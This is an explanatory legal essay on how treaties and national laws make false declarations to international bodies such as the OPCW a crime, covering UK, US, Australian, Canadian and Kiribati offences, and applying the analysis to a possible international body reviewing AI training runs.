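# Making it a national crime to lie to an international body: treaty practice and its use for AI

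## Why a false declaration to an international body may not be a crime

Many treaties require states, and through them private companies, to declare certain facts to an international body, which checks the declarations and reports its findings to its members. A declaration is false if it is untrue or misleading, including by omission. These bodies generally cannot prosecute anyone, so lying in a declaration is a crime only if some country's law makes it one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a good example because almost every state has joined it and its reporting duties extend well into ordinary industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers it.

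### From the plant to The Hague

Suppose a plant in England makes 14 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes that can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. The Convention lists it in part B of Schedule 2, between chemicals with little or no peaceful use (Schedule 1) and those that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). A site that handles more than 1 tonne a year of a part B chemical must be declared, and one that handles more than 10 tonnes is also liable to routine inspection. If the manager reports 9 tonnes, the site is still declared, but inspectors lose their Schedule 2 grounds for visiting it.

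A plant would have to repeat the lie to avoid inspection. The inspection threshold applies to any of the previous three calendar years and to the forecast for the next one, so one honest report of 14 keeps the site eligible. Inspectors might also come for another reason, such as a large output of some other organic chemical. But a plant that had under-reported from its first year could stay below the threshold indefinitely, and its false figures could prevent the Schedule 2 inspection most likely to expose them. One stated aim of these inspections is to compare production with the declaration, and inspectors may look at records and take samples.

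The 9 goes first to the UK's National Authority, the government office that collects firms' declarations and deals with the OPCW. Every member state must have one. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, which implements the Convention in the UK, the minister can serve a notice on any person demanding information needed for the Convention's purposes. So the firm owes its answer to the British government, under British law. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says the office deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025, nine of them made Schedule 2 declarations on past activity, while 253 supplied data on smaller quantities, which the UK collects without any minimum and passes on as national totals.

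From that office onwards, the duty belongs to the state. The Convention requires each state party to make the annual declaration within 90 days of the end of the year; the UK filed its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025. The filing gives the plant's name, owner and address, but the firm has made no promise to the OPCW. The UK owes the other members a declaration in the agreed form and must let inspectors in. In return, the OPCW owes its members confidentiality and inspections no more intrusive than necessary. When the manager writes 9, he gives a false answer to his own government, which then files an inaccurate declaration with The Hague in good faith. These are separate wrongs under separate bodies of law, and only the manager's could be tried in a criminal court.

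Whether a false declaration reaches the international body depends largely on how carefully the national authority checks it. An authority that only forwards declarations will pass on false ones. According to the explanation that accompanied India's implementing bill, reproduced on the legal database Indian Kanoon, the Indian National Authority is responsible for checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness.

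### Why the treaty cannot convict the manager

Treaties bind the states that join them, not companies. In most countries, nobody can be convicted under a treaty clause that calls for punishment until the legislature has made the conduct an offence in national law. The OPCW therefore tells its members that they must write the Convention's obligations into their own laws and regulations and make breaches punishable at national level.

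The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bond v. United States* (2014) shows how far a national offence can differ from the treaty it implements. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had spread two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, and a trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

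The Supreme Court described the Convention as "not self-executing". It creates obligations only for states, and American courts had nothing to enforce until Congress passed the 1998 Act, the year after the United States ratified. Between ratification and the Act, the country owed duties to the other members that it could not enforce as federal law against its own citizens. The Court overturned Bond's conviction without settling what the Convention covered, because prosecutors had charged her under the Act. It read the Act in light of the constitutional division of power between Washington and the states, and concluded that it did not reach a local assault. Nobody in the case had lied to the OPCW, but the same point applies to false declarations. Even if diplomats agree that something should be a crime, national judges will decide the case on the legislature's words, using their own rules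 of interpretation.

It is debatable how firmly American law holds that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime. *Guest Post* (Dodge, 2013), a commentary by a law professor who had filed a brief in the Bond case, traces the rule to 1793, when the federal government prosecuted a man named Henfield for violating treaties, with no statute behind the charge. The prosecution failed, and Congress passed such a statute the next year. In a comment on the post, Marty Lederman objected that no Supreme Court decision establishes the rule.

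The rule may not apply elsewhere. Dodge notes that some countries give treaties direct effect even in criminal law, and have done so with this Convention. That probably helps very little with false declarations, because the Convention places the duty to declare on "each State Party" and its article on national penal laws does not mention false reports by firms. A judge who applied the text directly would find no offence of lying on a form, no required state of mind and no sentence.

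### When a firm lies to its own government

British law does cover the manager who writes 9. Under the 1996 Act, a person who receives a notice and knowingly makes a false or misleading statement in reply faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The offence is complete once the manager submits the false reply, regardless of what later happens to the figure in The Hague. It is also about as easy to prosecute as such a crime can be, because the liar, the paperwork and the deceived party are all in one country. Singapore's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* (Law Revision Commission, 2000) also has a section on false or misleading statements and documents, next to its sections on supplying information.

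The offence applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", so a manager who misread a gauge commits no offence by passing on the wrong number. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is a different and lesser offence, which carries a fine but no prison term.

A state can penalise a firm that misreports without prosecuting it. A regulator can impose an administrative fine itself, usually on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and the fine leaves no criminal record. The fines for false or missing information in the 1996 Act are criminal penalties, because a court imposes them after a conviction. The Act also lets the minister revoke a licence by serving a notice, without a trial, which may harm a company whose business depends on the licence more than any fine would.

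A thiodiglycol plant has no such licence to lose, though, because the Act requires licences only for Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK granted individual licences to just 11 organisations in 2025. Short of prosecution, the Act gives the government little to use against the plant.

### When a firm lies to the inspectors

Suppose that inspectors visit the plant after all, and the manager shows them doctored batch records or tells them that output was 9 tonnes. This time he has deceived the international body directly, and the 1996 Act fits the facts much less well. Its section on inspections makes it an offence to refuse certain requests from the police or the British escort, to tamper with installed instruments, or wilfully to obstruct the inspection team, but it contains no separate offence of lying to an inspector.

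A prosecutor could argue that a false answer obstructs an inspection. This is a reasonable argument, but a court might well think that obstruction means getting in the way, and the maximum penalty for obstruction is a fine. A manager could therefore face two years in prison for writing a false number on a government form, but at most a fine under this Act for giving the same number to the inspectors the form was meant to inform. Officials can get round this by serving a new notice that asks the manager the inspectors' question again. If he repeats the lie in his reply, he commits the more serious offence. This works only if the inspectors tell the government what they heard and the government is willing to ask.

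### When the government is the liar

National criminal law is weakest where the state itself deceives the body. Syria, the leading example, joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, more than 1,300 tons, by January 2016, but could never verify that the declaration was complete.

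A special team went through 27 rounds of consultations with the Syrian authorities, who amended their original declaration 20 times. Of the 26 issues the OPCW raised, 19 were still open when the Assad government fell in December 2024, and these involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. The OPCW concludes that the former authorities "continually, but unsuccessfully, tried to mislead" it. The deception failed in the sense that the OPCW never accepted the declaration, but after a decade of questions it still did not have a true account.

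No Syrian prosecutor was going to charge anyone for this while the people responsible ran the state. Even in a country with independent courts, the law has gaps. Under the 1996 Act, the Crown (the British state) cannot be criminally liable; a court can only declare its conduct unlawful. Individual officials are subject to the Act, but the offence described above covers only false replies to a notice. An official who altered the plant's figure on its way to The Hague would not be replying to a notice, so prosecutors would have to look for another law.

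That leaves the OPCW's own procedures, which all apply to states. The organisation receives declarations and sends inspectors, and by the end of August 2025 it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, though none ever has. Such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing committee, vote to stop it.

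If the OPCW's staff doubt a declaration, they must first raise the matter with the state concerned, then report anything they cannot resolve to the Council. The Council can ask the state to fix the problem by a deadline and can inform the other members. Under the article reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the conference of all member states can suspend a state's rights under the Convention, recommend collective measures against it, or bring the case to the United Nations. The conference cannot expel the state under the Convention.

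*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the purpose of these sanctions as restoring compliance as soon as possible, which is different from punishing whoever broke the rules. The OPCW cannot charge, fine or imprison anyone, and none of its sanctions falls on a company. If its inspectors discovered the missing 5 tonnes at the English plant, they would raise the matter with the British government, and British authorities would decide whether to prosecute the manager.

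### The same problem for AI

An international body that reviewed AI training runs, the large computations that produce new models, would likewise get most of its information from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They would tell it how much computing power a run used, what the safety tests found and which safeguards were switched on. If the body reviewed only runs above a certain size, a developer could avoid review by reporting a run as slightly smaller than it was, just as the plant drops out of inspection at 9 tonnes. Outsiders might have less to check the figure against. Schedule 2 declarations break down imports and exports by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's numbers with its trading partner's, but a training run can begin and end inside a single company's data centres. The body would have no police or courts. Unless the developer's own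 country had already made the false statement a crime, the body could do no more about the people who made it than complain to their government.

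## Writing the treaty duty to criminalise

The most effective step treaty drafters can take against false declarations is to require every member to make them a crime. A provision that requires states to criminalise certain conduct is called a penal clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one, but it covers making and using chemical weapons much more clearly than it covers false declarations.

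### The penal clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The clause is in the first paragraph of the OPCW's *Article VII*. That paragraph places a general duty on each state party to "adopt the necessary measures to implement its obligations under this Convention", followed by more specific ones. Under subparagraph (a), a state must prohibit natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (companies and other organisations) on its territory from "undertaking any activity prohibited to a State Party", and must enact penal legislation "with respect to such activity". Subparagraph (b) bars the state from permitting such activity in any place under its control. Subparagraph (c) requires it to extend the penal legislation to its own nationals when they act abroad.

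The explicit duty to pass penal laws therefore covers only activities that the Convention prohibits to states. Most of these are in Article I: developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, preparing to use them, and helping anyone else to do so. A manager who reports 9 tonnes of an ink ingredient instead of 14 has done none of these things. The duty to declare is in a different article, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI*. Filing an inaccurate return fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "prohibited activity".

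If the missing 5 tonnes went into mustard gas, prosecutors would hardly need an offence of false declaration, because they could charge the people involved with making a weapon. The gap matters when there is no weapon or nobody can prove there is one.

The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note from the Director-General to the member states, gives some support for reading the clause more widely. It explains that the prohibited activities are "first and foremost - but not exclusively" those in Article I. It also lists other conduct that some members "deemed it necessary" to punish, including false declarations about weapons stockpiles, refusing access to inspectors and disabling monitoring instruments. But that wording describes a choice more than a duty. The false declarations on the list also cover only those due from states with chemical weapons to destroy. False figures from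 an ordinary factory would have to come under a looser heading, "grave" violations of national implementing rules, and all the examples under that heading concern inspections.

A better argument starts from the general duty. Article VI also requires each state to take "the necessary measures" to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes, and to submit its industry to verification. A government that cannot make firms answer truthfully cannot reliably send accurate figures to the OPCW, so some penalty for lying looks necessary. This is probably right, but it does not show that the penalty must be criminal. A state that imposed administrative fines on firms could reasonably claim to have met the duty. Even for the prohibited activities, penal legislation "may involve either criminal or administrative sanctions", according to the OPCW note, and it would be odd to demand more for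 a wrong figure in a declaration.

The fifth paragraph of Article VII requires each state to inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. This lets the OPCW see whether a state punishes false declarations, but gives it no clear rule to cite against a state that has no such offence.

### Lies told abroad

Subparagraph (c) is narrower still. It covers acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", which the 1998 note defines "as distinct from legal persons". If the English company moved its reporting to an office abroad and a local employee there changed 14 to 9, the Convention would not require the UK to extend its criminal law to the employee, who is not British, or to the company for what it did abroad.

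The UK would have no duty to extend an offence of false declaration to a British employee in that office either. A state must extend abroad only the laws "enacted under subparagraph (a)", and these concern prohibited activities. If a state creates such an offence on its own initiative, it can decide whether the offence applies abroad.

Some states go well beyond the minimum. According to the same note, Sweden applies its offence to anyone, regardless of nationality or where the act took place. Other states apply their criminal law abroad only to a few specified crimes, so their courts would need express words in the statute to cover acts committed elsewhere. The absence of such words may do little practical harm when the false form arrives in the firm's own country, because prosecutors can often argue that the offence took place there. But that depends on national rules about where an offence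 happens.

### How the OPCW's drafting kits deal with the gap

Governments that need to write an implementing law can start from the OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), which sets out sample provisions with blanks for states to fill in. The OPCW's lawyers warn on its first page that these are "not meant as model provisions" but as illustrations. Provision 6.12 makes it an offence to fail to comply with the licensing or declaration regime, including record-keeping, or with "any other requirement to provide information" under the law. According to footnote 51, the provision covers "the submission of false or misleading information", though it does not explicitly mention it.

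The OPCW's lawyers clearly wanted states to punish false declarations, but it is less certain that 6.12 would achieve this in court. The kit suggests that regulations should specify which activities firms must declare, by what procedure and with what documents. A firm that sends the right form and attachments on time but reports a wrong number has arguably complied with such regulations. Prosecutors would answer that a duty to declare an activity is a duty to declare it truthfully, and many judges would agree. But a parliament that copied 6.12 into its statute would omit the footnote, and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly.

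The gap is easy to close. The British Act already does so by making it an offence to knowingly make a false or misleading statement. Eleven years before the OPCW's kit, Tanzman and Kellman (1999), in *Measures to Implement the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for a regional seminar in Nairobi, offered governments a prototype statute assembled from laws that states had already passed. One of its sections provides for a fine or court order against anyone who "makes false declarations". Another makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly give an inspector a statement that is "false or misleading in a material particular". This second provision would catch a manager who lies to inspectors in person, a case the British Act handles badly.

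The 2010 kit may also cover him, though less directly. It requires the staff of an inspected plant to "provide all relevant information and data requested by the international inspectors", and 6.12 punishes failure to meet any requirement to provide information. Lying is therefore an offence if a false answer counts as a failure to provide information. The kit also makes it an offence to obstruct verification, but it is similarly unclear whether lying counts as obstruction. Its notes advise states that "person" should include companies. The kit goes further than the Convention on acts abroad by the state's own nationals, because it covers every offence in the law, including 6.12, but it still leaves out companies' acts abroad.

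Later guidance contains less on false declarations. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) covers "initial measures", the minimum laws that every state party should have, even if it has no weapons or plants to declare. Its Article 23 repeats the offence of failing to comply with the declaration regime, but omits the footnote. Another article has the government set up a full declaration regime only "should the circumstances require". A small state could therefore pass the kit and have an offence of breaching rules that nobody has written yet. This does little harm while the state has no chemical industry, but if a plant opens later, the government has to remember to write the rules.

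The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a planning guide with a checklist for governments, lists penal sanctions as an obligation only for activities that the Convention prohibits. To deal with wrong figures, it advises National Authorities to compare declarations with other sources, look for discrepancies before sending anything to The Hague, and have plants keep the underlying records. It also suggests that governments consider whether industry is "sufficiently incentivised" to supply the information, but leaves them to decide whether to use prosecution as an incentive. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for people drafting laws, has the same gap. It requires reporting by people and companies, but its line on penalties covers only chemical weapons and scheduled chemicals.

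The OPCW looks for somewhat more than these checklists suggest when it assesses its members' laws. Its status report (OPCW, 2019) counts a state as having rules on reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals only if "a sanction is applicable in the event of non-compliance" by people and companies. Here too the test is non-compliance, and the report does not distinguish between failing to report and lying in a report.

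Tanzman and Kellman found that nearly all the states they studied had penalties for failing to report or for reporting misleading information, which is the best evidence that a general duty can be enough. However, they could only study states that had passed laws, and in November 1998 only 40 of the Convention's 119 members had told the OPCW of any implementing measures. The states that legislate early are likely to be those with competent ministries and a chemical industry to regulate, so we can't assume that the others would punish false declarations without a specific duty to do so.

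### Treating the lie as a lie to the state's own courts

International courts faced this problem early because they depend on witnesses they usually cannot punish. *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, the law firm Bird & Bird's guide to Europe's new patent court, explains what happens without a treaty rule on lying witnesses. The Hague Evidence Convention, under which courts in one country obtain testimony from another, has no such rule, so a witness who lies can be punished only if the national perjury law covers foreign proceedings. Dutch law has an article on perjury before an international court, but a witness from a country without one may go unpunished.

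An assimilation clause closes this gap by requiring a state to punish a lie to an international body as it would punish a lie to its own courts or officials. Article 30 of the Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union is a very short example. A member state must treat a witness's or expert's violation of an oath "as if the offence had been committed before one of its courts" hearing civil cases, and must prosecute if the Court asks.

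The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has a longer version of this duty. Article 70 lists offences such as giving false testimony under oath and presenting evidence that the party knows is forged. Each member must extend its criminal laws on "offences against the integrity of its own investigative or judicial process" to these offences when they are committed on its territory or by one of its nationals. The court can also try the offences itself, with a maximum sentence of five years, so the national laws are a backup.

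An assimilation clause is attractive for a treaty on declarations. In the case of the English plant, it would require Parliament to punish a lie to the inspectors as severely as a lie on the government's form. The clause could do this in one sentence, without any argument in The Hague about definitions.

The clause only extends a state's existing offences, though, so a state that does not punish firms for lying to its own regulators has no duty to punish them for lying to the international body. The two court statutes also have a simple domestic comparison, because nearly every country has a law against false testimony, but declarations have no such obvious equivalent. A chemical declaration might resemble a tax return, a customs form or an environmental permit, and the penalties for lying on these may differ widely within one country. A treaty would need to name the domestic offence to match,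 or governments would pick the one with the mildest penalty.

### Naming the lie, or setting the penalty

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 specifies the false statements it covers. Article 8 requires states to prohibit companies from keeping off-the-books accounts, recording non-existent expenditure or using false documents in order to bribe foreign officials or hide the bribery. A judge would therefore not have to decide whether a false entry counts as "non-compliance". The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but they may be "civil, administrative or criminal". The convention does require states to make the bribery itself a crime, so its negotiators chose a weaker duty for false records.

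MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, does roughly the reverse. Article 4 covers breaches of any of its requirements, including the duty to keep an accurate record of the ship's oil, which officers have sometimes falsified to hide illegal dumping. The article, as reproduced in South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (Acts Online, 1986), requires penalties "adequate in severity to discourage violations" and "equally severe irrespective of where the violations occur". A state that suspects a foreign ship must either bring proceedings itself or pass its evidence to the government where the ship is registered.

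Each state judges for itself what counts as adequate. In 1986 Chris Smith, a British MP, asked the government how it had met this duty. The minister answered that 1983 regulations set fines of up to £1,000 or £50,000, depending on the offence (Hansard, 1986). He did not explain why these sums would discourage a shipowner, and the treaty did not oblige him to. Compliance would be easier to check if the treaty specified a penalty, but inflation erodes a fixed sum, and a minimum prison term would be hard to reconcile with many countries' sentencing laws.

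### Detailed declarations without a penal clause

The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is very exact about declarations but leaves out punishment. The 1997 model text lists at length what a state must declare, including the buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines and its exports of certain equipment. For some sensitive private research that the state neither funds nor controls, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. No article requires the state to make it a crime for a firm to file a false report. If something looks wrong, the IAEA can ask the state to explain and seek access to the place, which puts it in much the same position as the OPCW.

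In the European Union, the European Commission can also act directly against nuclear firms. Under the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, operators of nuclear plants report their material to the Commission, and its inspectors check the accounts. If a firm breaks the rules, Article 83 lets the Commission issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place the firm under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material.

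In 1990 the Commission used the third of these powers against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany and had exported enriched uranium to the United States without reporting it as the rules required. The Commission placed the firm under administration for four months. The Court of Justice dismissed the firm's challenge in 1993.

With a power like this, the international body could act against the English plant even if parliament had not passed the right offence or no prosecutor took an interest, and it could act on careless reporting as well as lies. But Article 83 does not provide for prison, and it relies on member states to enforce the sanctions. It also relies on those states having already agreed to let a common institution give orders to their companies, and few other treaties have such an agreement behind them. Four months under administrators is probably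 easier for an owner to bear than a criminal record is for a manager. A treaty could therefore use both direct sanctions on companies and national offences that reach individual managers.

### Choosing the words

The table applies the four kinds of national duty to the manager who reports 9 tonnes to his own government.

| Wording | Must the state make his lie a crime? | In its favour | Against it |
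|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to take "necessary measures" | Probably not; an administrative fine may be enough | Fits any legal system and covers problems that the drafters did not foresee | Other members have little ground for complaint if the state does nothing |
| Named offence | Yes, if the clause also requires a criminal penalty | Anyone can check the statute book for it | Takes longer to agree, and a clumsy definition leaves gaps |
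| Assimilation clause | Yes, if the state already punishes similar lies to its own officials | Short, and uses law that local judges know | Weak domestic law stays weak |
| Penalty standard | Only if another clause creates the offence | Gives other members an argument against token fines | Each state judges its own penalties |

The wordings work well together. A treaty could name the offence, so that no state could overlook it, and use assimilation to set the sentence, so that no state had to rewrite its sentencing law. It could keep the general duty as a fallback. A penalty standard adds the least on its own.

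Yet negotiators often settle for the general duty, for some reasonable reasons. Legal systems differ over whether a company can commit a crime and whether carelessness can be criminal. The sample provisions in the OPCW kit of 2010 have blanks for the level of intent, the prison term and the fine, which suggests its lawyers thought they could fix little for every country. Under the 2019 framework, too, much of what is necessary depends on a state's own circumstances, such as the size of its chemical industry. A precise clause may also force a government to get a new criminal offence through its parliament before it can join the treaty, and some would rather stay out. Less respectably, governments may also prefer a vague duty because others cannot easily accuse them of breaking it.

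Firmer wording has been hard to agree in other negotiations. In the 1990s, diplomats tried to add declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had neither. One draft called for "penal legislation with respect to the obligations under the Protocol". This would have covered false declarations better than the chemical treaty does, because making declarations would have been one of the obligations. But the phrase was in square brackets, which mark words that negotiators have not agreed, and the talks collapsed in 2001. The assimilation clause in the Rome Statute was also in square brackets at one stage, but it was kept in the final treaty.

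Vague treaty wording causes problems only later, when a case crosses a border. States often help each other with evidence or extradition only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, a condition called double criminality. The 1998 OPCW note warned that missing offences, or penalties that differ too much, could block legal assistance. If one state makes a false declaration a crime and its neighbour punishes it only with a small administrative fine, the first state may be unable to extradite a manager who has moved next door, even though both governments can truthfully report that they have taken the measures they thought necessary.

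## Drafting the national offence and deciding whom it reaches

A government that agrees to punish false declarations still has to write the offence, and the wording determines which lies a court can punish. The prosecutor must prove every element, meaning every fact the statute requires for guilt. These are usually that the accused made a statement to a certain recipient, that it was false or misleading, that the falsehood mattered, and that the accused knew of the falsehood or took the risk of it. The OPCW publishes a compendium of laws from members that have reported comprehensive legislation, to help other governments draft their own. The laws of Australia, Canada, Kiribati, the UK and the United States are all included, but they treat a manager who makes 14 tonnes of a chemical and reports 9 differently.

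### Who makes the statement

Under the British *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, only "a person on whom a notice is served" can commit the offence of giving a false reply to it. If the minister serves the notice on the plant manager, he can be charged directly. If the minister serves it on the company, a false reply is the company's offence, and the manager is liable mainly through a separate section on company offences. That section covers a "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer" who consented to the offence, connived at it or let it happen through neglect.

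English judges read "manager" narrowly in clauses like this. In 1992 the Court of Appeal held that similar wording in a fire safety law did not cover the assistant general manager of a bookshop, because Parliament had meant people with real power over company policy. Someone who runs one plant for a large chemical group may also fall outside the clause.

The UK's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000*, which implements the country's Additional Protocol with the IAEA, avoids the difficulty. Its offence applies to any person who makes the false statement, regardless of whose name is on the government's letter. Australia's chemical weapons law takes the same approach.

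The offence may still miss a manager who knowingly gives a wrong figure to a colleague, who then signs the form in good faith. Courts in common-law countries would often treat the manager as having acted through an innocent agent, but drafters can avoid the argument by covering anyone who makes a false statement "or causes another person to make" it. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* also requires an authorised officer to sign a company's reply when the government demands information, so investigators have at least one name to start with.

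### Who receives it

Canada's and the UK's chemical weapons laws have opposite gaps. Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995, as consolidated in 2013) forbids knowingly making a false or misleading statement during an inspection to an international inspector or the accompanying Canadian official. It does not mention false figures in firms' reports to the government. The UK's 1996 Act expressly covers false replies to the government but not lies to OPCW inspectors.

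Section 80 of Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* covers false statements to both national officials and international inspectors. As originally enacted, it lists the minister, the officials who run the system, Australian inspectors, OPCW inspectors and anyone else performing a function in relation to the Act. The statement can be spoken or written, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison regardless of who receives it. Kiribati has two separate offences. Section 13 covers false documents that people prepare for the government, and section 24 punishes anyone who "wilfully obstructs, hinders, resists, or deceives" an international inspector. The British obstruction offence lacks the word "deceives", which would have settled whether the offence covers lying.

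The UK's nuclear law is better than its chemical one here too, since it expressly covers false information given to IAEA inspectors. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* also confirm that the offence applies "whether the information is given voluntarily or not". Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the false statement must answer a notice or a requirement in regulations. A firm that wrote to the ministry unprompted and falsely said it had stopped making thiodiglycol would commit neither offence.

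Even the wider statutes do not clearly apply to a false email from a company to an official at the international body's headquarters. The British nuclear offence covers inspectors who are "exercising powers" under the Act, and the Australian offence covers OPCW inspectors whom the minister has formally recognised. An Australian prosecutor could try to rely on the phrase about anyone performing a function in relation to the Act, but an official in The Hague works under the Convention, and it is doubtful that this is the same thing.

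### Section 1001 and the route a report takes

The United States has no special offence for a false chemical declaration. Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, makes it unlawful "willfully to fail or refuse" to keep required records or submit required reports, and another section covers inspections. The statute sets civil fines of up to $5,000 for each reporting or recordkeeping violation and $25,000 for each inspection violation, and each further day of an inspection violation counts as a new one. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, listed inflation-adjusted maximums of $9,624 and $48,119 in August 2026. For a civil fine, an administrative law judge only has to find that the violation more likely than not occurred. Anyone who knowingly breaks either set of rules also faces a criminal fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

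A manager who falsely reports 9 tonnes has still submitted a report. A prosecutor could argue that a false report does not satisfy the duty to report "in accordance with" the rules, but would have little reason to, because a stronger law is available. Section 1001 of Title 18, the general federal false-statement law, punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The law clearly covers the manager's false figure because plants send their chemical reports to the Commerce Department.

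Section 1001's jurisdiction requirement matters a great deal for international bodies. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a matter is within an agency's jurisdiction when the agency has power to exercise authority in that situation. In another case that year, it held that the accused need not have known that the matter was federal. The lie also need not be told directly to a federal official. If the manager deceived OPCW inspectors on American soil, a court would probably apply section 1001, because a federal statute authorises the visit and federal officials escort the team.

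But suppose an international body collected reports directly from firms, as an international AI body might do with frontier developers' training runs. No American agency would receive the figure or have a decision to make about it, so the defence would have a strong argument that section 1001 did not apply. Whether the same lie was a crime could then depend on where the firm sent the report.

The law can fix this in two ways. It can require firms to report to a national office that passes the information on, as the chemical convention's system does, so that the general offences nearly every country already has for lying to officials apply. Or it can add the international body and its staff to the list of recipients to whom lying is an offence, as Australia did for inspectors. Reporting through governments is slower and lets each government alter or withhold what its own firms say. Listing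 the body lets it deal with firms directly, but only works in countries that pass such a law. A well-drafted statute would do both, since a firm that reports to its government may still have to answer the body's follow-up questions.

### False, misleading and incomplete reports

To prove that a declared figure is false, the prosecutor has to prove the true one. This is much easier if the law makes the plant keep the evidence. Germany's 2024 amending law, the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), requires plants that declare Schedule 2 chemicals to record all movements of the chemical and of the substances immediately before and after it in the process. They must also draw up an annual balance and keep their records for five years. If the balance does not add up, the federal export control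 office can order the firm to explain. A manager who wanted to hide 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol would therefore have to hide the matching raw material too.

Some declared figures are forecasts, and lies in forecasts are harder to prove. A plant that forecasts 9 tonnes and makes 14 may have had a good year. The prosecutor would need to show, perhaps from an order book or an internal production plan, that the manager did not expect 9 tonnes when he wrote the forecast. Drafters can make this test explicit by treating a forecast as false if the person who gives it does not believe it.

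Whether an offence covers only "false" statements or "false or misleading" ones can decide a case. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a Chicago politician had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans and later told a loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the statute, which prohibited false statements to certain lenders, did not cover statements that were misleading but true. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether this one was false. A plant manager could similarly mislead by truthfully reporting 9 tonnes from the east production line and leaving out the 5 from the west line. The British, Australian and Kiribati offences all cover misleading statements, so this would probably not help him there. In the United States, prosecutors would probably turn to the concealment part of section 1001,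 for which courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the missing fact.

Kiribati's law is the clearest on omission, because it covers a person who "omits any matter" and so makes the document misleading. Other statutes cover an omission only if it distorts something the person did say. A firm that says nothing commits a different and often lesser offence. This is so in the UK and Australia. Australia's 1994 text set a fine of 100 penalty units (the government revalues the unit from time to time) for an operator who failed to notify a plant as the law required, and two years in prison for a false statement.

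Some countries punish failure to report less severely than a false report. This is reasonable when officials know whom to ask, because a missing reply is easier to notice than a false one. It is less sensible when a plant has never appeared on any list, because its owner does at least as much harm by staying silent as by filing a false form. A simple answer is to give deliberate failure to report the same maximum penalty as a false report, as Canada and Kiribati do.

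### Materiality

Many of these offences apply only if the statement is false "in a material particular". The usual American test for section 1001 is whether the statement had a natural tendency to influence the decision of the body to which it was made, or was capable of doing so, even if it did not succeed. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that the jury, not the judge, must decide whether a statement is material. This requirement protects people from prosecution over trivial errors. The British Act of 1996 has no such requirement and relies on prosecutors not to charge, for example, a manager who knowingly rounds 14.2 down to 14.

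Declaring 9 tonnes instead of 14 is plainly material, because it puts the plant below the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. Declaring 14 tonnes instead of 19 is more debatable, since the plant is liable to inspection either way. The prosecutor could argue that it is still material because inspectors compare production with the declaration, and 5 missing tonnes would affect what they looked for.

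A harder question is whose decision a false statement must be capable of influencing. The firm makes its statement to its own government, but the OPCW chooses which plants to inspect. A defence lawyer could argue that a false number was immaterial because the National Authority would have forwarded any number it received. The argument is not strong, because the National Authority also has to decide what to declare and whether anything looks wrong, but a drafter can rule it out by defining a material statement as one capable of influencing a decision by either the National Authority or the international body.

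### What the accused knew

The mental state is usually the hardest element to prove, since the accused can nearly always claim the false statement was a mistake. Prosecutors look for a second set of books or an email in which someone discusses keeping the plant under 10 tonnes.

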